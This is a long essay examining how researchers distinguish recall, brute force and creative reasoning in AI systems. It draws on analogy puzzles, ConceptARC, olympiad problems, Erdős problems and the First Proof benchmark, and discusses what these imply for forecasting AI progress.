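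Another way to find out how a solver works is to change something that matters to one strategy but not to another. For example, a solver could be asked to add the numbers from 1 to 80, which total 3,240, rather than the familiar 1 to 100. A solver that answers 5,050 has almost certainly recalled the sum from 1 to 100, while one that answers 3,230 has more likely made an arithmetic error. The most useful changes are therefore those where each strategy would lead to a different answer, not just a lower score.

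When the score falls, the altered problem may simply be harder. Researchers can check this by giving both versions to people. They can also test separately whether the model has the simpler skills that the new version requires.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, used both checks. They gave letter puzzles to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models. A typical puzzle asks what "g h" should change to if "a b" changes to "a c". Most people say "g i", because the second letter moves one place along the alphabet. The participants then solved puzzles with the same rules in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, part of which ran `@ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. If `@ %` changes to `@ ^`, then `# ~` should change to `# {`, because the second symbol moves two places along the list.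 Everyone saw the alphabet in order before solving the puzzles. These are the percentages of expected answers:

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

In the Latin alphabet, the models averaged 73%, 11 points higher than the children. With symbols, the models averaged 34% and the children 67%, according to the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study. The new alphabets did not make the puzzles harder for people, so the drop in the models' scores needs an explanation specific to the models.

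Some models did worse on the symbol puzzles partly because they had trouble with the symbol list itself. When Stevenson and colleagues asked for the symbol before or after a given one, Llama did poorly with the invented alphabet. But Claude did about equally well with all three alphabets, so trouble finding the neighbouring symbol can't explain why it did worse on the symbol puzzles.

A further test used one rule at a time. The models had no trouble repeating symbols, even in an unfamiliar alphabet, but all of them struggled to go back one place or forward two places in the symbol list. Unlike repeating a symbol, these rules depend on the order of the list. This suggests that the models relied on the alphabetical order they had learned in training and were poor at using a new one from the question. These results are better evidence about the models' strategy than the overall drop, because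 they show which part of the task went wrong.

The scoring somewhat favours people. If "a b" changes to "a c", the rule could also be that the last letter becomes "c", so that "g h" changes to "g c". Stevenson and colleagues accept that this literal answer could be correct, but count it as an error because people tend to prefer the other rule. People never gave literal answers, while the models gave them 5% to 21% of the time. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65% to 78% and Llama's from 60% to 68%, both above the children's 66%. Some of the gap is therefore due to a preference for a different rule rather than an inability to find one.

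Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell had found a similar pattern with older GPT models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which used shuffled alphabets and alphabets of symbols. They checked that the models could generally identify what came before and after each letter. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives the average scores as 75.3% for 136 people and 45.2% for GPT-4. But the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it wrote and ran a program that turned the letters into numbered positions. Stevenson and colleagues reply that this is very different from what children do. This is a fair objection if the question is whether models reason like children, but people who accept unfamiliar methods could say that GPT-4 had found a good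 way to use a new alphabet.

All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. Stevenson and colleagues also limited each reply to 10 tokens, so the models had no room to write out their reasoning, whereas a child can run a finger along the list and count. We therefore can't infer from the scores how well current models would do if they could write out the positions of the symbols first.

Equal scores on both versions would not show which strategy the model used either, because its method might depend on something the alteration left unchanged. Published alterations also become less useful over time, because developers can train models on them.

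### Asking for the rule

A stated rule can reveal more than an answer because it applies to many cases. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for both a rule and an answer in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler, each built around one of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

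The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text, with numbers from 0 to 9 standing for colours. They had to produce the final grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An *intended* rule uses the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples.

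In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude chose the second smallest of the least frequent numbers and got the right answer. The numbers were an arbitrary code for the colours, so a person looking at the coloured grid could not have used this rule.

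These are the results in percent for models that could use the programming language Python:

| Model | Right grids, text | Right text grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

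Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overestimates the models' abstract reasoning in text and underestimates it in images. The conclusion about images seems well supported, because all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with understanding the rule. This is a good example of Firestone's point that a superficial limit can hide an ability.

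The comparison between people and models working in text is less certain. The researchers could not classify the rules for about 19% of people's right answers, because the rules were unclear, missing or otherwise unusable. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share of people's right answers with such rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. Counting only right answers with intended rules, o3 solved at most 55% of the puzzles in text, while people solved between 54% and 68%. People are clearly ahead only if most of their unclassified rules were intended. The wording of the rules gives some support for this, since people more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

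The format may also explain part of the difference. People might use number patterns too if they had to solve the puzzles from tables of numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that others had used scores in the same text format to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions. Their results count against those claims but don't show that people and models would choose different rules if they saw the puzzles in the same format.

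The researchers checked whether the stated rules were faithful by comparing them with the grids. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid matched the rule. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition would have passed the same check, since carrying the 1 does give 95. The check is more convincing when a model states an unusual rule and makes exactly the mistake that rule would produce, because another method would probably have given a different grid.

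A model may also use different rules for the same puzzle at different times. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times each, the stated rule fell into the same group in all three runs only about 55% of the time, although the overall percentage in each group stayed stable. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves that puzzle.

Beger and colleagues did not test models released after these three. A follow-up by Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), covers newer models, but only ones that anybody can download. It introduces 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids rather than the three test grids in ConceptARC. A solver that relies on an accidental feature of the examples may get one or two grids right but is less likely to get all ten.

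The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had a 63% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. If it always solved either all ten grids in a puzzle or none, the 93% and 23% figures would both be 63%. The actual results lie between these extremes, so the model seems to have used a reliable method on some puzzles and a partial or error-prone one on many others.

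Failing one grid out of ten doesn't prove that a model has the wrong rule. A solver that knows the rule but has a 10% chance of drawing each grid incorrectly would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how often people would make such slips. It also didn't ask the models to state their rules, which would have helped distinguish slips from misunderstandings.

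The models tested on both sets averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones. This might be because the originals, which have been public since 2023, were in their training data. But the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the new counting puzzles show the count as coloured stripes over the original grid, while ConceptARC usually shows it as a separate bar. Mondorf and colleagues say only that they can't rule out contamination.

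They also recorded each model's internal state after it had read a puzzle's three examples, and compared these states across puzzles. In up to 73% of comparisons in Qwen3.5-27B, the states were closer for two puzzles that required the same kind of action, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two that required different actions. Chance would give 50%. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%. So the model's internal state reflects the kind of change a puzzle involves, and not just what the grids look like. The researchers have not yet shown that the model uses this information to produce its answers. They suggest testing this by altering the internal state and checking whether the model then applies a different action.

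### Splitting answers statistically

In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) try to infer a model's strategies from its answers alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and varied only the position of the correct one. The model got about 43% right when the correct option always came first and 24% when it always came last.

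From such differences, they estimate how often the model memorizes (M), reasons (R) or guesses (G). They assume that reasoning always succeeds and that guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Memorizing always succeeds if the correct option is in the position the model favours, and otherwise a quarter of the time. If a is the accuracy when the correct option is in the favoured position and b is the accuracy when it is elsewhere, then

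a = M + R + G/4

b = M/4 + R + G/4.

The three shares add up to 1, so the equations give

M = (a − b)/0.75, R = (b − 0.25)/0.75 and G = (1 − a)/0.75.

For example, if a is 0.80 and b is 0.45, the model memorizes about 47% of the time, reasons 27% and guesses 27%.

However, M measures a preference for a position, such as always choosing the first option when in doubt. Most people would call that a form of guessing. A model that had memorized the text of every correct answer would choose the correct answer in any position, so a and b would both be 1, and the formula would give 100% reasoning and no memorization. Block's conversation machine, given a table of correct answers, would get the same result.

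Radha and Goktas support their method by showing that the accuracy it predicts closely matches the accuracy they observed. But the algebra produces this match, because they calculate the three shares from a and b, and putting the shares back into the equations returns the same a and b. The match can fail only when the formulas give an impossible share, such as a negative share for reasoning when b is below 0.25. That may be why the predictions were worse on questions the model rarely got right.

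The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini was sensitive to the order of the options, but not how much the model recalled. GPT-4o-mini is an older model, and it had to answer without working through the question first. To separate recall from reasoning, researchers would have to vary something that recall depends on, for instance by comparing questions published before and after the model's training.

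### Creative and brute-force solutions

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, judge the style of the solution instead. They collected 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles from a public website and tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and several from DeepSeek. They distinguish brute-force solutions from creative ones, which use an insight to make the problem smaller.

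One puzzle asks for a six-digit number and gives a clue about the sum of that number and the five others made by rotating its digits. Across the six numbers, each digit appears once in each place, so the sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416723, whose digits add up to 23, this gives 2,555,553. The human solution started with this shortcut, which quickly left only a few candidates. In its solution, o3 used the clue last, writing out all six numbers and adding them. Both methods give the same total, but the written solutions clearly show that they are different.

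All the models solved many puzzles without brute force, but all also used it on some that people had solved without it. The stronger models used it less. All the models used it less when prompted to reason rigorously and avoid guessing, but this hardly affected how many puzzles they solved. With the rigorous prompt, o3's score stayed at 79.6% on the mathematical puzzles and rose from 68.4% to 71.2% on the logical ones. So the style of a solution depends partly on the prompt, and a model that uses brute force may be able to find a shorter solution if asked.

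The researchers had o3 classify the solutions, including its own. They checked by hand, on 20 examples for each model, that o3 could tell right answers from wrong ones, but deciding whether a solution is creative takes more judgement. They also asked o3 to count the creative steps in solutions to the 30 hardest mathematical puzzles. After leaving out a few unsuitable solutions, it counted an average of 4.0 in DeepSeek V3's solutions and 2.0 in its own. But only 10 of the 26 DeepSeek solutions were correct, compared with 21 of o3's 29. Either DeepSeek V3 had more good ideas and used them badly, or the count doesn't measure creativity very well.

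Even a perfect judge would see only the finished solution. A model could search through many cases in its hidden reasoning and then present only the shortcut it found. An elegant solution may also come from memory, since the puzzles and their answers are public. Han and colleagues take the models' imperfect scores as a sign that contamination is not a serious problem, but Model A recalls 60% of the answers and still scores only 68%, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out contamination. The style of a solution can help distinguish brute force from insight, but it doesn't show whether the insight was new to the model.

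Psychologists have also tried to test creative thinking directly. *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now superseded. The models did better at finding unusual uses for a brick and at naming a word that links three others, such as "cake" for "cream", "baking" and "wedding". They did worse on tasks meant to measure the thinking processes behind creativity, such as seeing a problem in a new way or picking the most creative idea from a list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' success probably comes from "non-creative mechanisms".

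However, these tests of process are also scored tasks, and a model can do well or badly on them for several reasons. One difference was that people traded novelty against usefulness when they judged ideas, while the models showed no such pattern. But a model that judges ideas differently from people could still produce new ones.

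## Does the strategy used predict success on new problems?

Knowing a solver's strategy helps a forecaster only if it predicts success on new problems better than the score alone does. Mathematics since 2024 offers a test. In 2025, several people examined how AI systems solved hard problems, concluded that the systems knew a great deal but were not creative, and recorded their predictions. AI systems have since attempted thousands of problems with no known solution.

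### A forecast based on a score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, expected it to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, high-school students have two 4.5-hour sessions to write full proofs for six problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post by a former olympiad silver medallist, describes how a related model did a few months later.

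OpenAI reported that this model, o3-mini on its high setting, solved 32% of FrontierMath using Python. But the post's author knew of no recent olympiad problem it could solve, and found it somewhat worse at school-competition problems than the author had been in ninth grade. One of these problems is to decide whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while also making a jump of each positive integer length exactly once. The model got this wrong every time, while four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader in Hungary solved it.

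The author attributes the difference to FrontierMath accepting only easily checked answers, such as whole numbers. Such problems tend to reward calculation and familiarity more than new ideas, and the author, who had helped choose problems for contests of this kind, had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. Reasoning time may also explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11% instead of 32%, and Glazer replied to the post that OpenAI's version had far more time to reason. With that much time, the model might have done better on proofs too.

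### AlphaProof and problem 6

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they earned 28 of 42 points, the equivalent of a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems into formal language.

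The hardest problem AlphaProof solved was problem 6, which only five contestants solved completely. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers for which, whatever x and y are, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take, which is 2. People usually begin by proving general facts about f. Setting y = x makes the two equations identical, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). It follows in a few lines that f never takes the same value twice and that f(0) = 0. Setting y = −f(x) then gives f(−f(x)) = −x, whichever equation holds. With facts like these, a person no longer has to consider both equations at every step.

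AlphaProof instead applied the given property to one combination of values after another until no case was left. Each application leaves two possibilities, so ten of them can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, although many end quickly in a contradiction. Greg Burnham, who discussed the proof for Epoch AI before the 2025 olympiad, pointed out that it resembles none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. He called the method "grinding" and suspected that most mathematicians would consider it a dead end for interesting problems.

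AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, which offer no obvious way to reach a solution through long, routine work. In problem 5, a snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start, but it remembers where the monster was. Trying the columns one by one could take 2,023 attempts, but a better strategy gets the snail across in at most three.

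On the first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. The rest of that monster's column must be safe. The snail can get underneath the monster from the left or right, and since the third row has only one monster, at most one of these routes is blocked. If the first monster is at the edge of the board, the strategy needs another trick. Finding this strategy takes almost no mathematical knowledge, so the problem is a fairly clean test of whether a solver can produce a new idea.

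### The 2025 olympiad

Burnham warned against reading much into medals. The score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, but people and AI systems find different problems hard. Suppose a system solves every problem that can be solved by laborious work or standard techniques, and none that needs a new idea. It would solve four out of six problems in a year when two need a new idea, as in 2024, and five in a year when only one does. It could therefore go from silver to gold without having improved.

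He therefore gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold but only a 5% chance of impressing anyone with its creativity. For general language models, he gave a 60% chance that one would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution, or solve problem 3 or 6 at all.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. Neither model solved problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says that the difficulty of the problems was unusually uneven. On a scale used by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and problem 6 was rated 50. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved the year before was rated 40.

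Language models solved problem 3, which Burnham had forecast was very unlikely. The problem was easier than problem 3 usually is, and the models used the same straightforward method that people use. Burnham's description of the models' methods was more accurate than his forecast. Problem 6 required a new idea and a long proof, and no language model even found the correct numerical answer.

People find Problem 1 easy, but the models approached it very differently. It involves n lines that together pass through every dot in a triangular array with n dots on each side. The triangle's boundary has 3n − 3 dots, and a line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them. For n ≥ 4, n such lines can't cover the whole boundary, because they pass through at most 2n of its dots. One of the lines must therefore run along a side, and removing it leaves the same problem with a smaller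 triangle. A person can see this in a picture, but both models needed paragraphs of algebra.

The score-based forecast's timing looks better now than it did in early 2025. Glazer was wrong about the models the public could use that spring, but an OpenAI model reached gold a few months later.

### Knowledgeable but not creative

Epoch AI also examined two models in more depth in 2025. The models' developers paid for both reports, but Epoch kept editorial control. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that xAI's model tended to use low-level calculation, relied on background knowledge and showed little of what people would call creativity. The mathematicians who read o3-mini-high's reasoning traces had formed a similar impression of that model.

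One contest problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° around the origin and asks where it meets the original in the fourth quadrant. Grok 4, like other models, wrote out the rotated curve's equation and got a fourth-degree equation. A person might notice that, because the parabola is symmetric, this rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. Points on that line don't move in the reflection, so the curves meet where the parabola crosses the line, and a quadratic equation is enough to find the intersection.

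On a hard problem from the US olympiad, a stronger version of Grok 4 got further than earlier models by using known facts about Gabriel graphs, a topic the contestants had probably never heard of, but its proof still had a mistake. On the snail problem, Grok 4 failed all ten times, even though the solution had been public for a year.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reached a similar conclusion about the public version of Google's gold-medal model. The model relied less on grinding in geometry, but it failed to solve either the snail problem or the problem AlphaProof had solved by grinding, with ten tries at each. Four of its tries at the snail problem gave the right answer, 3, but all four used a strategy that doesn't work.

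The same report gives a reason to doubt that a lack of creativity would hold the models back for long. It describes background knowledge and creativity as "somewhat fungible", because a solver who knows more has less to invent. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems had rated how much background, precision and creativity each one required. Deep Think's success fell as the ratings rose, with correlations of −0.22 for background and −0.24 for precision, but only −0.09 for creativity. The ratings are rough, so this is weak evidence. But if a lack of new ideas had been the main obstacle, creativity should have had the strongest correlation. Perhaps the ideas that the problem writers had to invent were already in the literature the model was trained on.

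### Old answers to Erdős problems

Research problems are a better test of this, because their answers are presumed to be unknown. Many of the early attempts used problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists over 1,200 of them on a website, and about half are still open.

Some of the first successes relied on recall. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

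Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar case involving two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. The model might have found the proof independently or drawn on the old paper, and no one could tell which from the proof alone.

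By 4 January, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody found an earlier proof, so the result was new. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes it as a minor problem that could be solved with known methods, so it does not contradict the diagnosis from 2025. Barreto and Price had also noticed that the model made little progress when told that a problem was open, so they worded the prompt to suggest that the problem was easier. A forecaster who had tested the model with a prompt that said the problem was open would have underestimated it.

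Two teams at Google DeepMind worked through the list systematically. The first, in January 2026, tried 700 problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The second, in May, solved nine of 353 at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The success rate rose from 0.6% to 2.5%, but the second team tried only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so the two rates may not be directly comparable.

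### The unit-distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a result that was harder to explain away. It concerned a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. If neighbouring grid points are 1 apart, each point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all these distances into 1.

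The number 65 works because it is 5 × 13, and both primes split into two factors among the numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives different points at the same distance from the origin, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But each new prime is larger and needs a larger grid, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

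OpenAI's model found a counterexample using, in Liu's summary, number fields and a Golod–Shafarevich argument. Number fields are larger number systems of the same general kind, in which a prime can split into many more factors. Golod–Shafarevich arguments can show that there are suitable fields of ever higher degree whose integers don't become too sparse. Each extra degree then multiplies the number of points, n, by roughly a fixed factor A and the number of neighbours by roughly a fixed factor B, so a point has about n^δ neighbours, with δ = log B/log A. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, δ would be about 0.1, which would be enough because any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture.

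Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and a group including Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Other people could build on this proof, although Burnham had expected grinding to lead nowhere in most interesting mathematics.

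### Successes and attempts

A single success is little help in predicting how a system will do on the next problem unless we also know how often it fails. A system that solves 1% of the problems it tries will solve one out of 100 and 40 out of 4,000, so its maker can announce many more breakthroughs just by running it on more problems.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that these belong to 372 families of results. If each family answers one problem, the success rate was at most about 9%.

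That figure assumes the proofs are right, and about half of them were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu, who helps to develop an AI proof checker, reports that the checker found mistakes in all eleven preprints it examined. Experts would have to confirm these findings and decide which mistakes are serious. The August proofs came with versions in Lean, which rules out most logical errors. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, a checked proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches the original problem, or that the result is new.

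*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes testing models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers, to avoid selecting for successes. Another way to avoid this is to fix the list of problems before anyone knows which ones the systems can solve.

### First Proof

In June 2026, the First Proof project used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The contributors wrote down beforehand what was new in their proofs and how hard the problems had been. They discarded one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper that nearly answered it.

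The organizers ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Two or three experts then refereed each anonymous solution as they would a journal submission. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions:

| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
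| Momus | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are harnesses built mainly around GPT-5.5 Pro, the model in the third row, while Momus uses a Google model. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of a technical fault, and a harness fault affected some of Momus's runs. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the developers' paper, counts six passes for their system and four for GPT-5.5 Pro alone on the nine problems that ProofCouncil attempted. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

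Problem 2 came close to a test of recall. Richard Schwartz had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. For First Proof, he restated the problem for surfaces made of triangles that can change shape, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to adapt it fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof. Two of them copied labels from his paper without citing it.

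Problem 5 went differently. It concerns an equation for a quantity, such as the temperature along a rod, that receives random disturbances everywhere and an extra push wherever it equals zero. The question is whether its long-run behaviour can follow more than one statistical pattern. The three contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't, and had written that the irregular push ruled out several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem. ProofCouncil controlled the push with a recent result, the stochastic sewing lemma, which made a Girsanov argument possible. It also proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

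The other systems failed on problem 5. GPT-5.5 Pro by itself cited a theorem as proving more than it does, at the difficult step. A forecaster who saw only that attempt would have wrongly predicted that a harness built on the same model would fail. But each system had only one run, so some of the difference may be luck.

Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. One exception was Problem 7, which all four systems solved even though it used a definition that its contributor believed to be completely new. The problem wasn't very hard, since the contributors had found the answer in a few hours, but the result suggests that unfamiliar material alone doesn't prevent these systems from solving a problem. None of them solved Problem 4. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempted proof relied on an invented theorem that stated what it had to prove, which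 it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor.

A third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), referees accepted nine solutions from ProofCouncil and seven from GPT-6 Astra. The other three systems had four, three and none accepted. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine probably reflects a real improvement, but the problems and the scoring had changed, so how much it improved is uncertain.

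### Borrowed tools

The unit-distance result and problem 5 both relied on existing tools. Whether using them was recall or creativity depends on the part of the work. The model could recall facts about number fields, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had published the idea that these facts could answer Erdős's question. Discovering this connection counts as creativity if straightforward use of background knowledge would not have been enough.

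Mathematicians treat such discoveries as original when people make them. In problem 3 of the second batch, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds. They said beforehand that the main novelty of their own proof was noticing a connection to a conjecture about sums of numbers. Someone who accepts that connection as a new idea can't dismiss the unit-distance proof just because it was built from known ideas.

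In its answer to problem 3, ProofCouncil produced something new but failed to recall a relevant published result, which also complicates the picture of AI as having knowledge but no ideas. The system proved the inequality for a family of probabilities that the referees considered new. Its main tool was a case, in slightly different form, of the conjecture that Milojević and Sudakov had connected to the problem. ProofCouncil did not recognize this, so it missed a published theorem that would have settled the question for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

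How much credit a borrowed tool deserves depends on how much work remains for someone who already has it. Schwartz's comparison between a student who knows his proof and one who doesn't is an estimate of that remaining work. For problem 2, the tool provided most of the solution. For the unit-distance problem, experts had known the relevant number theory for decades, but none had used it to solve the problem. However, the two fields were not as far apart as they may seem, because the best construction had used the factorization of numbers a + bi since 1946. The model developed this connection much further than anyone else had.

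The model may have used brute-force search, trying thousands of methods it recalled until one worked. People sometimes do this too, on a smaller scale. Outsiders can't easily check whether the model did. For the ten results of August 2026, OpenAI published an account of how each proof came together, but the model wrote it from reasoning traces that the company kept private. Liu adds that researchers in the field have said that some key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. If so, the model would deserve less credit for those proofs, even if they look original compared with the published literature.

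### The 2025 diagnosis in hindsight

The diagnosis fits the models of 2025 well, including their failures on problem 6 of that year's olympiad and on the snail problem. Some of the weaknesses Epoch described persisted a year later. Deep Think had cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the stated results, and First Proof's referees found the same fault in newer systems. The referees also complained that solutions covered the routine parts in detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One mathematician told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions he had seen to First Proof's first batch of problems had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

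The strategy used was a poorer guide to how well the next models would do. The unit-distance proof appeared about ten months after Epoch's report on Grok 4. Epoch had written that AI could come to do a mathematician's job through much more training or through different methods, but gave no date. A strategy depends on the model and its harness, and developers can change both within months. Trends in scores would have better predicted the speed of progress, though not which problems would remain hard.

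Epoch had also expected progress to come in a different order. Its report on Grok 4 said that scientific breakthroughs should become more likely once AI could solve problems like the snail problem. This assumed that research needs the kind of creativity that the best olympiad problems test. But those problems are designed so that background knowledge doesn't help, which removes the models' greatest advantage. Researchers can use all published work, so Epoch's own remark that knowledge can replace creativity should apply most strongly to research.

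Even the most ambitious recent claims leave open how far this goes. Liu reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released it as a Lean formalization, reportedly 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. If the proof holds up, mathematicians will still have to work out whether it rests on a new idea, a new combination of known ideas, or a case analysis like AlphaProof's but far larger.

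## Which people should AI be compared with?

About five years ago, OpenAI gave a set of simple arithmetic word problems to an early AI system and to children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the AI system 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. OpenAI's researchers also wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The system was 5 points behind one group of children and, if the researchers were right, 45 points behind bright pupils who were slightly older. Anyone who measures a capability gap has to decide which people to test, how much time they get, what they may look up and whether they can work together.

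### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find out how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty people took part, and each had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or a very strong competition record. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

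The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium setting, solved five problems, or 22%. That was better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined, which solved eight problems, or 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

Each problem is worth more than 4 points, so the model's lead over the average team is less than one problem. The 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on problems like these is also wide, from about 10% to 42%, because there are only 23 problems.

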